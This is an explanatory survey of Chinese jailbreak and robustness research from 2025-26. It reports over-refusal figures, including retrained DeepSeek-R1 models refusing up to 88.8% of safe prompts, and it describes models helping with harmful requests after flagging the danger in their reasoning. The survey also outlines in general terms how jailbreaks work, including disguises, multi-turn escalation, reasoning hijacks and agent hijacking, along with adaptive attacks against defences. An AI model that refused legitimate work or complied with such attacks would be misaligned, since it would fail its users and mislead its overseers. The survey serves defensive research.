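# Chinese research on jailbreaks and adversarial robustness of large language models in 2025

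## What jailbreak research is, and who does it in China

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to produce content that its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers study how often jailbreaks succeed, why they succeed, and what makes a model withstand them. This work is part of the wider study of adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour when someone chooses inputs to break it. Universities, state-backed laboratories and companies in China published many such studies in 2025, when Chinese developers were also releasing powerful models for anyone to download.

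### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference training, they collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark the better one, and adjust the model towards answers of that kind. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a defence paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, started from 50,000 samples. Half concerned safety, including 3,000 jailbreaks. The other half were ordinary helpful exchanges, included to keep the model useful because safety training often reduces a model's general ability.

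The STAIR team argues that standard safety training teaches models to refuse by reflex, and that this refusal depends largely on the first few words of the answer, such as "sorry, I can't". An attack that gets the model past those words often gets the rest of the harmful answer too. Earlier researchers called this weakness "shallow alignment", and it is the usual explanation for why a model can refuse a blunt request and then grant the same request in disguise.

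A jailbreak differs from an ordinary error because someone disguises a request to make the model fail. A model that invents a court case, or misses an obvious danger in a plain question, fails without anyone trying to make it fail. Because jailbreakers search for failures, good behaviour in normal use is weak evidence of safety. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, put 313 malicious requests to QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and scored its compliance from 0 to 1. It scored 0.04 on the plain requests, which is close to perfect refusal, and 0.75 after a second model had reworded them as attacks.

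### What the researchers measure

The PandaGuard framework, which Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used to test 49 models, has four parts: an attacker, a target model, a defender and a judge. The attacker A turns a harmful request P into a hostile input P′ = A(P). The target model M answers, with the defence D acting on either the input or the output. The judge J then decides whether the result is harmful. Developers of the model and the defence aim to minimise the average of J(D(M, P′)) over all the requests. If the judge scores each result as either 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, that average is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

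The attack success rate depends on the judge as well as on the model. The simplest judges are rules that look for a refusal at the start of the answer, but this doesn't show whether the rest is dangerous. Many teams ask another language model to grade the answer instead. Human graders remain the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. Shen and colleagues use a model that grades on a scale, and they count an attack as successful only if it gets the top score of 10. A team with a lower threshold would report a higher rate from the same answers.

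A model that refuses everything also has a low attack success rate, so researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The RealSafe-R1 team retrained smaller versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones. The share of safe prompts fully refused rose from 4.8% to 18.8% for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The team describes the change as a "slight increase", which is hard to reconcile with the smaller model's result.

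Finally, results depend on how much access the tester has to the model. White-box testers have the model's parameters, so they can read its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and calculate which change to an input would push it hardest towards a harmful answer. Black-box testers can only send inputs and read replies. Access also limits which defences are possible. Anyone can put a filter in front of a closed commercial model, but changing how the model itself processes a request requires access to its parameters.

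### The research groups

Tsinghua did its 2025 work on defences with RealAI, a Chinese AI company. STAIR trains a model to reason through the risks of a request before it answers, and RealSafe-R1 applies a similar idea to DeepSeek's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The two papers share several authors, and their listed affiliations also include Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the companies Alibaba and Baichuan. Before the DeepSeek boom, Tsinghua and RealAI researchers had worked together on how doctored images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

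PandaGuard comes from the BrainCog Lab at the Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. Its lead authors also belong to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The group built shared testing tools, whereas the Tsinghua papers each propose a defence. Other researchers can use these tools to vary only the attack or the defence while keeping the model and the judge fixed.

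Shanghai AI Laboratory is a major state-backed institution in this field. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of a national AI safety institute, describes the laboratory's main aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry, and notes that it does relevant safety work although safety is not its stated focus. The laboratory built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on dangers such as malware and biological harm. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in July 2025 it published a risk mitigation strategy and the results of its own frontier risk evaluations with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance.

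Fudan University in Shanghai had an established language-processing group well before 2025. Its earlier work includes ToolSword, a framework for testing whether models stay safe when they use external tools.

Companies contribute mostly as research partners and by publishing their own safety practices. One STAIR author holds posts at both Tsinghua and Alibaba, and *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, covers an Alibaba report on the firm's alignment measures, content screening and red teaming (attacking its own systems to find faults). Such disclosure is rare. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Developers had published safety results that SemiAnalysis could match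 to the model for 31 of them, and had done so by launch day for only nine. The companies may well test in private, but much of what the public knows about how these models behave under attack has to come from outsiders.

### How fast the field has grown

Concordia AI keeps the best running count of Chinese AI safety research. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. It described work on robustness as strong, but the most popular direction was alignment, the effort to control what AI systems are inclined to do.

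The same report identified 11 key research groups, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who appeared among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three frontier safety papers. Fudan's language group, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Tsinghua groups were among the 11.

Concordia AI released its 2026 edition in July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports the edition's main figures, about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The number of key groups had risen to 28, including 20 at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

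These numbers are good evidence that the Chinese field grew several times over in two years, but they cover all of frontier safety, from watermarking to biological risk, and don't count jailbreak papers separately. The 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later ones are for single months, which conference deadlines could easily push up or down. Concordia AI also tightened its definition of a key group between its 2023 and 2024 reports, so 11 and 28 may not be quite comparable.

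### What drew researchers in

In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download. The RealSafe-R1 paper gives that openness, along with frequent reports that R1 failed to refuse harmful requests, as the reason for trying to repair the model. The team also noticed that R1 often flagged the danger of a request in its written reasoning and then helped anyway, which suggested to them that it could recognise risk but had never learned how to respond to it.

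Open weights made the repair both possible and desirable. The team had R1 generate 15,000 examples of cautious reasoning that ended in refusal, trained the smaller R1 models on them, and published the results for others to use. Outsiders could not have retrained a model whose weights a company kept on its own servers. DeepSeek had also left room for outsiders to work on safety. AI Frontiers notes that the company was absent from the second round of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies.

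But R1 cannot explain the whole rise. Concordia AI's monthly count had already more than doubled by spring 2024, and STAIR used Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. R1 seems to have given a growing field an urgent and unusually accessible subject.

State testing is a plausible second cause, though its link to academic work is looser. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, administers those voluntary commitments and also runs safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the first round of 2026, for which companies register. CAICT also studies much more than jailbreaks. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates part of its 2025 governance report, and the only safety benchmark results in that part concern hallucination, the invention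 of false statements. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Deliberate misuse gets official attention elsewhere, and *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Official demand was more explicit by 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, included safety guardrails and the safety of AI agents among its priorities for the year. It also describes a new working group under the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a CAICT official among the vice-chairs. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a state-led benchmark. These reports show that the state wants such tests and that a leading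 laboratory helps to shape them. It is an inference that state demand led particular university teams to take up jailbreaks in 2025.

The rules on content are a third possible cause, and they give "safety" a wider meaning in China than it usually has elsewhere. The Chinese term for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, also covers AI security. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A technical document that TC260 issued in 2024 sets test thresholds for such duties. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a bank it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those in a bank it ought to answer. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public therefore has a legal reason to worry about both successful attacks and over-refusal,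 and the content its model must withhold includes political speech. Observers in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) think Chinese frontier developers treat safety more as a compliance obligation than as a research priority.

The evidence on the academic papers points the other way. STAIR and RealSafe-R1 cite the use of language models in medicine, law and education as their motivation, and they rely on international test sets covering harms such as violence, deception and hate. Some Chinese tests do mix the two conceptions. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, for example, scores models on both standard harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. A refusal rate from such a test is not directly comparable with one from a test of only violent or criminal requests.

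## What the tests found, and how far the success rates can be trusted

Three large Chinese test suites from 2025 reported attack success rates from below 3% to 78%. Some models withstand attacks much better than others, but a good deal of the spread comes from which attacks and judges the testers chose and how they calculated the rates.

### Where models fail

Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey from Henan University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, follow jailbreaks from text-only models to models that accept images and sound, and then to agents, which can use tools and act for a user. Six weaknesses come up repeatedly in the survey and in the test papers of 2025:

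- A program can search for text that makes a model comply, and the result often reads as nonsense to a person.
- A disguise, such as fiction or a less common language, can get a harmful request past a model's safety training.
- A long conversation can arrive at harmful content through messages that each look harmless.
- A reasoning model may write intermediate steps that justify a harmful answer, and then give that answer.
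- Images and sound can get past safety measures that work on text.
- Hostile input can make an agent take an action its user never asked for.

An attack on an agent can succeed without producing any harmful text. In the survey's example, a user asks an agent to put 20 apples in a shopping cart, and an attacker makes it add 10 bananas instead. A judge looking for harmful text would miss this failure. The three suites below test only text, so they are a poor guide to images or agents.

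### Three Chinese test suites

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote *JailBench* in Chinese at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Of the three suites, *PandaGuard*, from the Institute of Automation, covers the most models. The state-owned operator China Telecom led *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), working with several universities.

| | JailBench | PandaGuard | TeleAI-Safety |
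|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | 40, in 5 domains | 10 | 12 |
| Harmful requests | 540 | 100 | 342 |
| Attacks | 20 jailbreak prompts | 19 methods | 19 methods (15 on closed models) |
| Models | 13 | 49 | 14 |
| Judge | Not named | 1 set of rules, 3 language models | 19 judges |
| Defences tested | None | 9 | 29, all on one model |

JailBench combines each of its 540 questions with each of its 20 jailbreak prompts, for a total of 10,800 tests. On average, the 13 models gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time on the plain questions and 59.0% of the time with the jailbreak prompts. GPT-4 did best under attack, though its rate rose from 0.2% to 34.5%. Mistral-7B did worst, at 78.1%.

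The suite's categories follow the Chinese standards committee's security requirements for generative AI, so one of its five domains is violation of core socialist values, which an English test of violence and hacking would miss. In averages calculated from the paper's results, the five Chinese models gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the plain questions in this domain, compared with 8.7% for the eight foreign models. Under jailbreak attacks, the rates were 58% for the Chinese models and 55% for the foreign ones. The Chinese models had apparently learned to refuse direct political questions, but jailbreaks overcame these refusals as easily as others.

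JailBench cannot show how much the Chinese language matters, because the team did not run the same questions in English. The test is also less distinctively Chinese than its categories suggest, because the team translated questions and jailbreak prompts from public collections and had ChatGPT write more questions where the Chinese categories had too few.

In PandaGuard, Shen and colleagues found much lower success rates. Without added defences, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, and more than 20% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B. The most effective of the 19 attacks had an average success rate of 24% across the models. Defences cut the rates by roughly a third to a half, but some used up to five times as much text processing.

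The difference in attacks explains part of the gap between the two suites. PandaGuard averages over strong and weak attacks, whereas the JailBench team chose its 20 prompts as the most effective of more than 1,000. Liu and colleagues present a high success rate as a merit of their test, and compare its 73.9% against ChatGPT with 53.1% for FLAMES, the next highest Chinese benchmark. A high rate is a reasonable aim for a tool meant to expose faults, but because the prompts were selected for their effectiveness, JailBench's 59% is a poor estimate of how models fare against jailbreaks in general.

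The two suites also led to different conclusions about whether larger and newer models are safer, and PandaGuard has the better evidence on both questions. The JailBench paper reports that larger models in the same family are more vulnerable, but it compared sizes in only two families, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with two sizes of each. PandaGuard tested far more models and found that larger ones tended to be safer within a generation. The JailBench paper also reports that newer models are consistently safer, but in its own results GLM-4-9B failed 75.0% of the time under attack, against 58.8% for the older ChatGLM3-6B. PandaGuard found no steady improvement over time, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5.

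TeleAI-Safety takes its categories from Chinese regulations and a 2025 national standard, and checks them against international lists of risks. Average attack success rates ranged from 11% for Claude 3.5 to 51% for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with GPT-5 at 28% and DeepSeek-R1 at 50%.

The success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 2% to 61% depending on the attack. Claude 3.5 had the lowest average rate, but the team's own attack, which works through a conversation, succeeded against it 40% of the time. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the highest rate for each model is arguably more informative than the average.

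Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason may weaken its safety, because attacks succeeded more often against DeepSeek-R1 (50%) than against Llama 3.1 (31%). The comparison can't support this, since the models differ in far more than whether they reason. Vicuna-7B isn't a reasoning model and did about as badly as R1, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a success rate of 21% against it, lower than most of the other closed models.

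The suite's 29 defences were all applied to Vicuna-7B, a model with little safety training. Their effects varied greatly by attack. A filter for statistically unusual text cut the success rate of one optimised-text attack from 58% to 3%, but cut that of the team's conversational attack only from 77% to 55%.

### How many tries count

The attack success rate is the share of tested requests for which the attack succeeds. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same input can fail once and succeed the next time, so testers have to decide how many tries each request gets.

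Three teams can test the same attack on the same model and report different success rates because they count success differently. If each try succeeds independently with probability 0.2, a team that allows one try reports 20%. A team that allows ten tries reports about 89%, because the probability that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. A stricter team that requires two successes in a row reports 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

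Assuming that the tries are independent is one extreme. At the other extreme, a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so ten tries give the same 20% success rate as one. Real models fall somewhere between, so nobody can convert a ten-try rate into a one-try rate without more data.

A German comparison of attacks contains a real example. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, tested 17 attacks on nine models, with 160 questions in 16 categories. An earlier version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gave detailed results for eight models. Most attacks in that version had one answer per question to succeed, but one method drew 50 answers to each unaltered question and scored a success if any was harmful. Its success rate across five open models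 was 68%, among the highest in the study.

On the same five models, asking each question once produced a harmful answer about 40% of the time. Fifty independent tries, each with a 40% chance, would almost always produce at least one harmful answer, so the real tries were far from independent. The extra tries helped with some questions but not others.

JailBench, by contrast, counts every pairing of a question and a jailbreak prompt separately, so its 59% is the chance that a single prompt works on a single question. Someone who tried all 20 prompts would almost certainly get harmful answers to a larger share of the 540 questions.

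*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), a study from the chip company Qualcomm, found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to succeed more than once. The researchers conclude that published rates are "systematically inflated" and cannot be compared across papers.

The second conclusion seems right, but whether the first holds depends on what a reader wants to know. Counting a single lucky success does exaggerate how reliably an attack works. But a one-try rate may understate the chance of success for someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions, because that person needs only one success and can keep trying. The instability also offers little lasting protection, because the Qualcomm team found a way to produce jailbreaks that recovered the lost 30 points.

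### What the questions and judges add

A success rate also has to be compared with how often the models give answers that count as harmful without any attack. In the earlier version of JailbreakRadar, the eight models did so 41% of the time. This is mostly because the question set includes political activities and undisclosed use of AI, which companies' usage policies restrict. The models went along with 86% of requests in the first category and 94% in the second, compared with 8% for terrorist content.

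Several attacks produced harmful answers less often than asking the question directly. One that encodes the question averaged 12%, and Llama 3 gave harmful answers 29% of the time across all the attacks, compared with 39% for the plain questions. A jailbreak with a 40% success rate on this question set may therefore work no better than asking directly. JailBench accounts for this by reporting the rate for plain questions alongside the rate under attack. The TeleAI-Safety team kept only requests that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused when asked directly.

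The judge can matter even more. Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score the same answers from Vicuna-7B. For one attack, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, the judges' success rates ranged from 2% to 98%. The paper's main results list the average of the 19, which is 74%. It is hard to say what that average measures when the judges disagree so widely.

As a remedy, the team proposes its own judge, in which several models debate each answer. That judge was one of the two that gave a success rate of 2%, while GPT-5 gave 97%. Debate may reduce the bias of any single model, but an outlier needs strong support from human graders before anyone adopts it as the standard. The judges agreed closely on another attack, for which all 19 gave rates between 49% and 51%.

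PandaGuard shows a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its rule-based judge, which only looks for an opening refusal, consistently gave higher success rates than the three language models used as judges. Shen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.07 to 0.13 between the rule-based judge and the language models. The language models agreed with each other moderately well. All the judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on hacking and economic harm, where an answer can be partly educational.

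Rule-based judges don't always err in the same direction, so readers can't apply a single correction to their results. In TeleAI-Safety, a rule that checks a response's opening words usually gave lower success rates than the language-model judges did.

Automated judges can be accurate, at least for a particular set of questions. JailbreakRadar used GPT-4 to check each answer against three criteria, including whether it contained what the attacker wanted, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer met all three. Three people then labelled 640 of the answers, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 95% of them. Checking a judge against human labels makes a published success rate more trustworthy than adding more automated judges does, because it ties the rate to what people regard as harmful.

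### What happens when there is a filter

Many published success rates describe a model on its own, but companies often run models behind filters that screen inputs and outputs. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by two German institutes and the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, tested ten attacks against six filters, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, and the paper concludes that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical danger.

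That headline result is weaker than it sounds, because one of the two strongest filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every plain harmless request, and a filter that blocks everything will catch the attacks too. The other, OpenAI's o3 model used as a filter, provides better evidence. It let through no more than 6% of any attack on Vicuna-7B while flagging 14% of the harmless requests. Those requests were deliberately close to dangerous topics, so it would probably flag a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary use.

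LlamaGuard, a filter that uses fewer resources, wrongly flagged only 6% of the harmless requests, but it missed between 0% and 45% of attacks on Vicuna, depending on the type of attack. The type it missed most often had obtained harmful answers to only 12% of requests in the first place, which fits the paper's observation that attacks that evade detection tend to be less effective.

In the earlier version of JailbreakRadar, the most successful attack's success rate fell from 85% to zero when Chu and colleagues switched on eight defences together. The rate for another attack, which splits a request into fragments, fell only from 62% to 34%. Ranking attacks by their success against an unprotected model can therefore mislead, because the top-ranked attack may be the easiest to block.

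Both studies mostly ran the attacks as published, and many of those attacks were designed to beat a model's safety training without accounting for a filter. The results are good evidence that older success rates overstate the threat to a filtered service, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the filter is there and adapts to it.

Filters also make it harder to compare closed and open models. The TeleAI-Safety team found that some attacks on closed models failed because they triggered the provider's content moderation. So the team's lower success rates for closed models partly reflect that moderation, while its rates for open models mostly reflect the models themselves.

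The main objection to the filter studies is that a filter protects a model only when someone runs it. A company that hosts DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen can add one, but a person who downloads the weights can leave it out. The unfiltered success rate is the relevant one for that person's copy, so the high rates in the Chinese suites cannot be dismissed as an artefact of testing models without filters. Even a low rate would offer limited reassurance, because anyone who has the weights can also try the attacks Mao and colleagues describe that change a model's parameters, which need no jailbreak prompt.

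## How the defences work, and whether they reach Chinese models

Chinese teams published three main kinds of defence in 2025: extra safety training, code that reads or changes a model's internal activations, and guard models, which screen inputs and outputs. Safety training changes a model's parameters, so unlike a filter, it is included when someone downloads the model. Most of the defences did well against known attacks, but few were tested against attacks designed to beat them.

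### Training a model to reason about safety

Zhang and colleagues designed STAIR to make a model check explicitly for risk instead of refusing by reflex. They first had GPT-4o respond to about 20,000 prompts, half about safety and half ordinary, with a series of titled reasoning steps and then a final answer. They discarded badly formatted and unsafe responses, then trained the model to imitate the rest.

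The model then generates its own training examples through a tree search. It proposes four possible next steps at a time, continues from some of them to a final answer, and grades that answer itself. Helpfulness H and safety S are each scored on a scale from −1 to 1, and the reward R is:

R = S·H + 2S

The reward for a safe answer (S = 1) is H + 2, between 1 and 3. For an unsafe answer (S = −1), it is −H − 2, between −3 and −1. Any safe answer therefore scores higher than any unsafe one, and being more helpful raises the reward for a safe answer but lowers it for an unsafe one. The search passes these rewards back to the earlier steps to estimate each step's value.

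The team pairs up steps that continue from the same point, and keeps a pair only if the better step has a high value and a clear lead. For a prompt x, earlier steps s, a better next step w and a worse one l, training minimises:

−log σ( β log[π(w|x,s) / π₀(w|x,s)] − β log[π(l|x,s) / π₀(l|x,s)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a step, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this round of training. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better step gains probability relative to the worse one. The team ran three rounds, each with new examples from the latest model.

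STAIR raised Llama 3.1's average score under two jailbreak methods from 0.41 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means no harmful help. Ordinary preference training raised it to only 0.51. With STAIR, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on everyday instructions also rose, from 26% to 39%, and its maths score rose slightly. When the model also searched among several candidate answers before replying, its safety score reached 0.94, level with Claude 3.5, but this took extra computing.

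The STAIR team tested whether the model refuses harmful prompts, but not whether it also refuses harmless prompts that resemble them, so it is unclear how much STAIR increases over-refusal. The team used existing attacks, none of which targeted the model's written reasoning. The model also grades its own answers, so it may reward a harmful answer when it doesn't recognise the harm.

Several of the same researchers took a simpler approach with RealSafe-R1. Zhang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks as it reasoned and to refuse clearly if a risk was obvious. They kept only the responses with an explicit refusal, 10,000 to plain harmful requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks. Giving R1 detailed safety policies had worked less well, because it sometimes avoided a strict rule by classifying the request under a more lenient category.

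Training on these examples cut the 32-billion-parameter model's compliance score, where 0 is best, from 0.73 to 0.27 under one attack and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. Coding scores fell at all five model sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The paper reports no loss of general ability, and the average across five tests stayed about level, but that average includes a truthfulness test on which every size improved. All 15,000 examples ended in refusal, which probably helps explain why the retrained models refuse so many harmless prompts.

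Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdvChain* that a model trained only on flawless reasoning never learns to recover from a mistake. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, the University at Buffalo and Huawei, found that reasoning that began safely could become steadily more harmful. Their graph of this "snowball effect" is weaker evidence than it looks because they plotted only cases that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, in which harm scores have to rise.

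Their remedy is to train the model on 1,000 examples. In 800 of them, another model takes a safe refusal and inserts a passage that starts to justify the harmful request, then one that corrects the error and returns to the refusal. The other 200 involve harmless requests, where the reasoning becomes needlessly cautious before correcting this and going on to help. Training maximises the sum of log P(c, a | x) over the examples, where x is the prompt, c the whole chain of reasoning and a the final answer. RealSafe-R1 uses the same kind of imitation training, but without the deliberate errors.

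Zhu and colleagues compared the two defences on the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

| | No added defence | RealSafe-R1 | AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | None | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack success, plain harmful requests | 51.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Attack success, first jailbreak set | 45.4% | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| Attack success, second jailbreak set | 26.0% | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Attack success, tampered reasoning | 74.7% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
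| Harmless prompts refused | 16.8% | 66.4% | 18.0% |

The team describes AdvChain's protection as "on par" with RealSafe-R1's, which is a little generous because RealSafe-R1 had the lower attack success rate in nine of ten comparisons across two model sizes, excluding the tampering test. AdvChain's main advantage is that it barely increased over-refusal. There was still a trade-off, since using more examples of needless caution and fewer of temptation reduced over-refusal but let more attacks succeed. Maths and coding scores changed by no more than two points.

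The tampering test gave each model a piece of reasoning that had already turned towards compliance. Zhu and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but they built the 150 test items from the original R1's reasoning and did not search for items that would defeat AdvChain. The items also closely resemble AdvChain's training examples, yet AdvChain gave only eight fewer harmful answers than RealSafe-R1 (14 against 22).

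The team's judge scored only the final answer, so harmful details in the reasoning did not count as a successful attack. This matters especially for AdvChain, because its training also teaches the model to write passages that justify harmful requests. An operator who shows users the full reasoning would need to check that reasoning separately.

### Reading and changing internal activations

A model's activations can indicate that a prompt is harmful even when the model complies with it. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect jailbreaks and then correct the model's response. Wuhan University led the work, which appeared at USENIX Security 2025, a major computer security conference.

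The method starts with 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts. For each prompt x, it records e(x), the activations at the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word) in one layer of the model. It then pairs harmful and harmless prompts at random and subtracts:

dᵢ = e(harmfulᵢ) − e(harmlessᵢ)

These differences form the rows of a matrix D. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a matrix, gives the single direction v that best accounts for them:

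D ≈ s·u·vᵀ

The number s measures the strength of the pattern, and u shows how much each pair contributes to it. The direction vₜ represents what the researchers call the toxic concept. Repeating the calculation with jailbreak prompts minus harmful ones gives vⱼ, the jailbreak concept. For each concept, the method uses the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most.

To check a new prompt, JBShield calculates two similarities:

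sₜ = cos(e(x) − average harmless activations, vₜ)

sⱼ = cos(e(x) − average harmful activations, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both similarities reach their thresholds, which the team set using the original 90 prompts. A plain harmful request should reach only the first threshold, and the model's ordinary safety training should handle it.

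When JBShield flags a prompt, it changes the activations h in the two chosen layers:

h′ = h + δₜvₜ in the toxic-concept layer

h′ = h − δⱼvⱼ in the jailbreak-concept layer

This strengthens the danger signal and weakens the push to comply, and the model then writes its own reply. The original prompts determine the size of each change. For example, δₜ is the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts along vₜ.

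Across five open models and nine attacks, JBShield cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. It did worst on Mistral-7B, where attacks still succeeded 10% of the time on average, and one type succeeded 36% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 2%, but that test is a poor measure of the correction step's effects, because the step runs only when the detector flags something.

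JBShield's main weakness is false alarms. It did well on ordinary harmless prompts, but the team also tested it on 850 harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. It wrongly flagged 81% of them on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, compared with 3% on Llama 2. The paper says performance "slightly declined" on the two worst models, which badly understates the problem. On those models, JBShield seems to react to the style of a jailbreak even without a harmful request, so people who write fiction or role-play could get needless refusals.

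JBShield also had the most demanding test against adaptive attackers of any defence covered here. The team redesigned three attacks to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept while seeking a harmful answer. The highest success rate on any model was 18%. The attack that reached it averaged 3.6% across the paper's model-by-model results, although the text gives the average as 0.4%. The other two attacks averaged 4.0% and 0.4%. These are good results, but the team used only 50 prompts per model for each attack, and outside attackers might find better methods.

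Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, adjust the activations for every prompt, by an amount that depends on the prompt. The team, from Harbin Institute of Technology and two Singapore universities, uses:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

AdaSteer steers the model's activations with two vectors, one that pushes towards refusal and one that pushes towards compliance. It sets the strength of each according to where the prompt's activations lie along two directions, one linked to refusal and the other to harmfulness. A likely jailbreak gets a strong push towards refusal, while a harmless prompt gets a larger push towards compliance to offset the refusal push.

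The average share of attacks blocked rose from 38% to 92% on Llama 3.1 and from 41% to 92% on Qwen2.5. Llama answered slightly more harmless prompts than before, but the share Qwen answered fell from 95% to 91%. Without the compliance vector, Llama answered only 74% of the harmless prompts. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues tested seven existing attacks on models of up to 14 billion parameters. "Adaptive" in their title means that the defence adapts to each prompt, not that it was tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

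*ForeSight* (2026) provides later evidence that activations can help detect harmful replies. Its detector uses the activations at the first token of a reply to predict whether the full reply will be harmful. On Qwen3-8B, it beat the strongest competing detector on all five test sets by 3 to 27 points on the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. An operator could therefore stop some harmful replies after the first token, but this requires access to the model's internals.

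### Guard models

A guard model needs no such access. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that Alibaba's Qwen team released in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard takes a user's prompt or a model's reply, along with the surrounding conversation and a safety policy. It labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe and identifies the type of harm. For replies, it also labels whether the model refused. A streaming version classifies each token as the model generates it, so an operator can interrupt a harmful answer.

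The team trained the main version on 1.19 million examples, most of them in languages other than English. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference. To find controversial cases, the team split the data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked examples on which the two disagreed as "controversial". Operators can treat that label as unsafe in a strict setting or safe in a lenient one.

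The report's headline comparison overstates the model's advantage on English prompts, because it uses whichever setting did better on each test set. Calculated this way, the 8-billion-parameter version has an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven sets of prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. An operator has to choose a setting without knowing the right answers, and the published scores average only about 86 in either setting alone, slightly below the rival. The advantage on English replies is more robust, at 82 to 84 compared with 80.

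Qwen3Guard also covers politically sensitive topics, which its policy defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's own Chinese test of such prompts, the largest version scored 88.6 in its strict setting, while the best foreign guard model scored below 50. The gap probably reflects the foreign models' lack of training on the subject more than their general quality.

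These evaluations use fixed collections of prompts and replies, so they don't measure how well the guard holds up when someone keeps rewording an attack until it gets through. An operator also can't tell from F1 scores how many ordinary users would get a false alarm. A guard leaves the main model's abilities intact, but running it takes extra computation.

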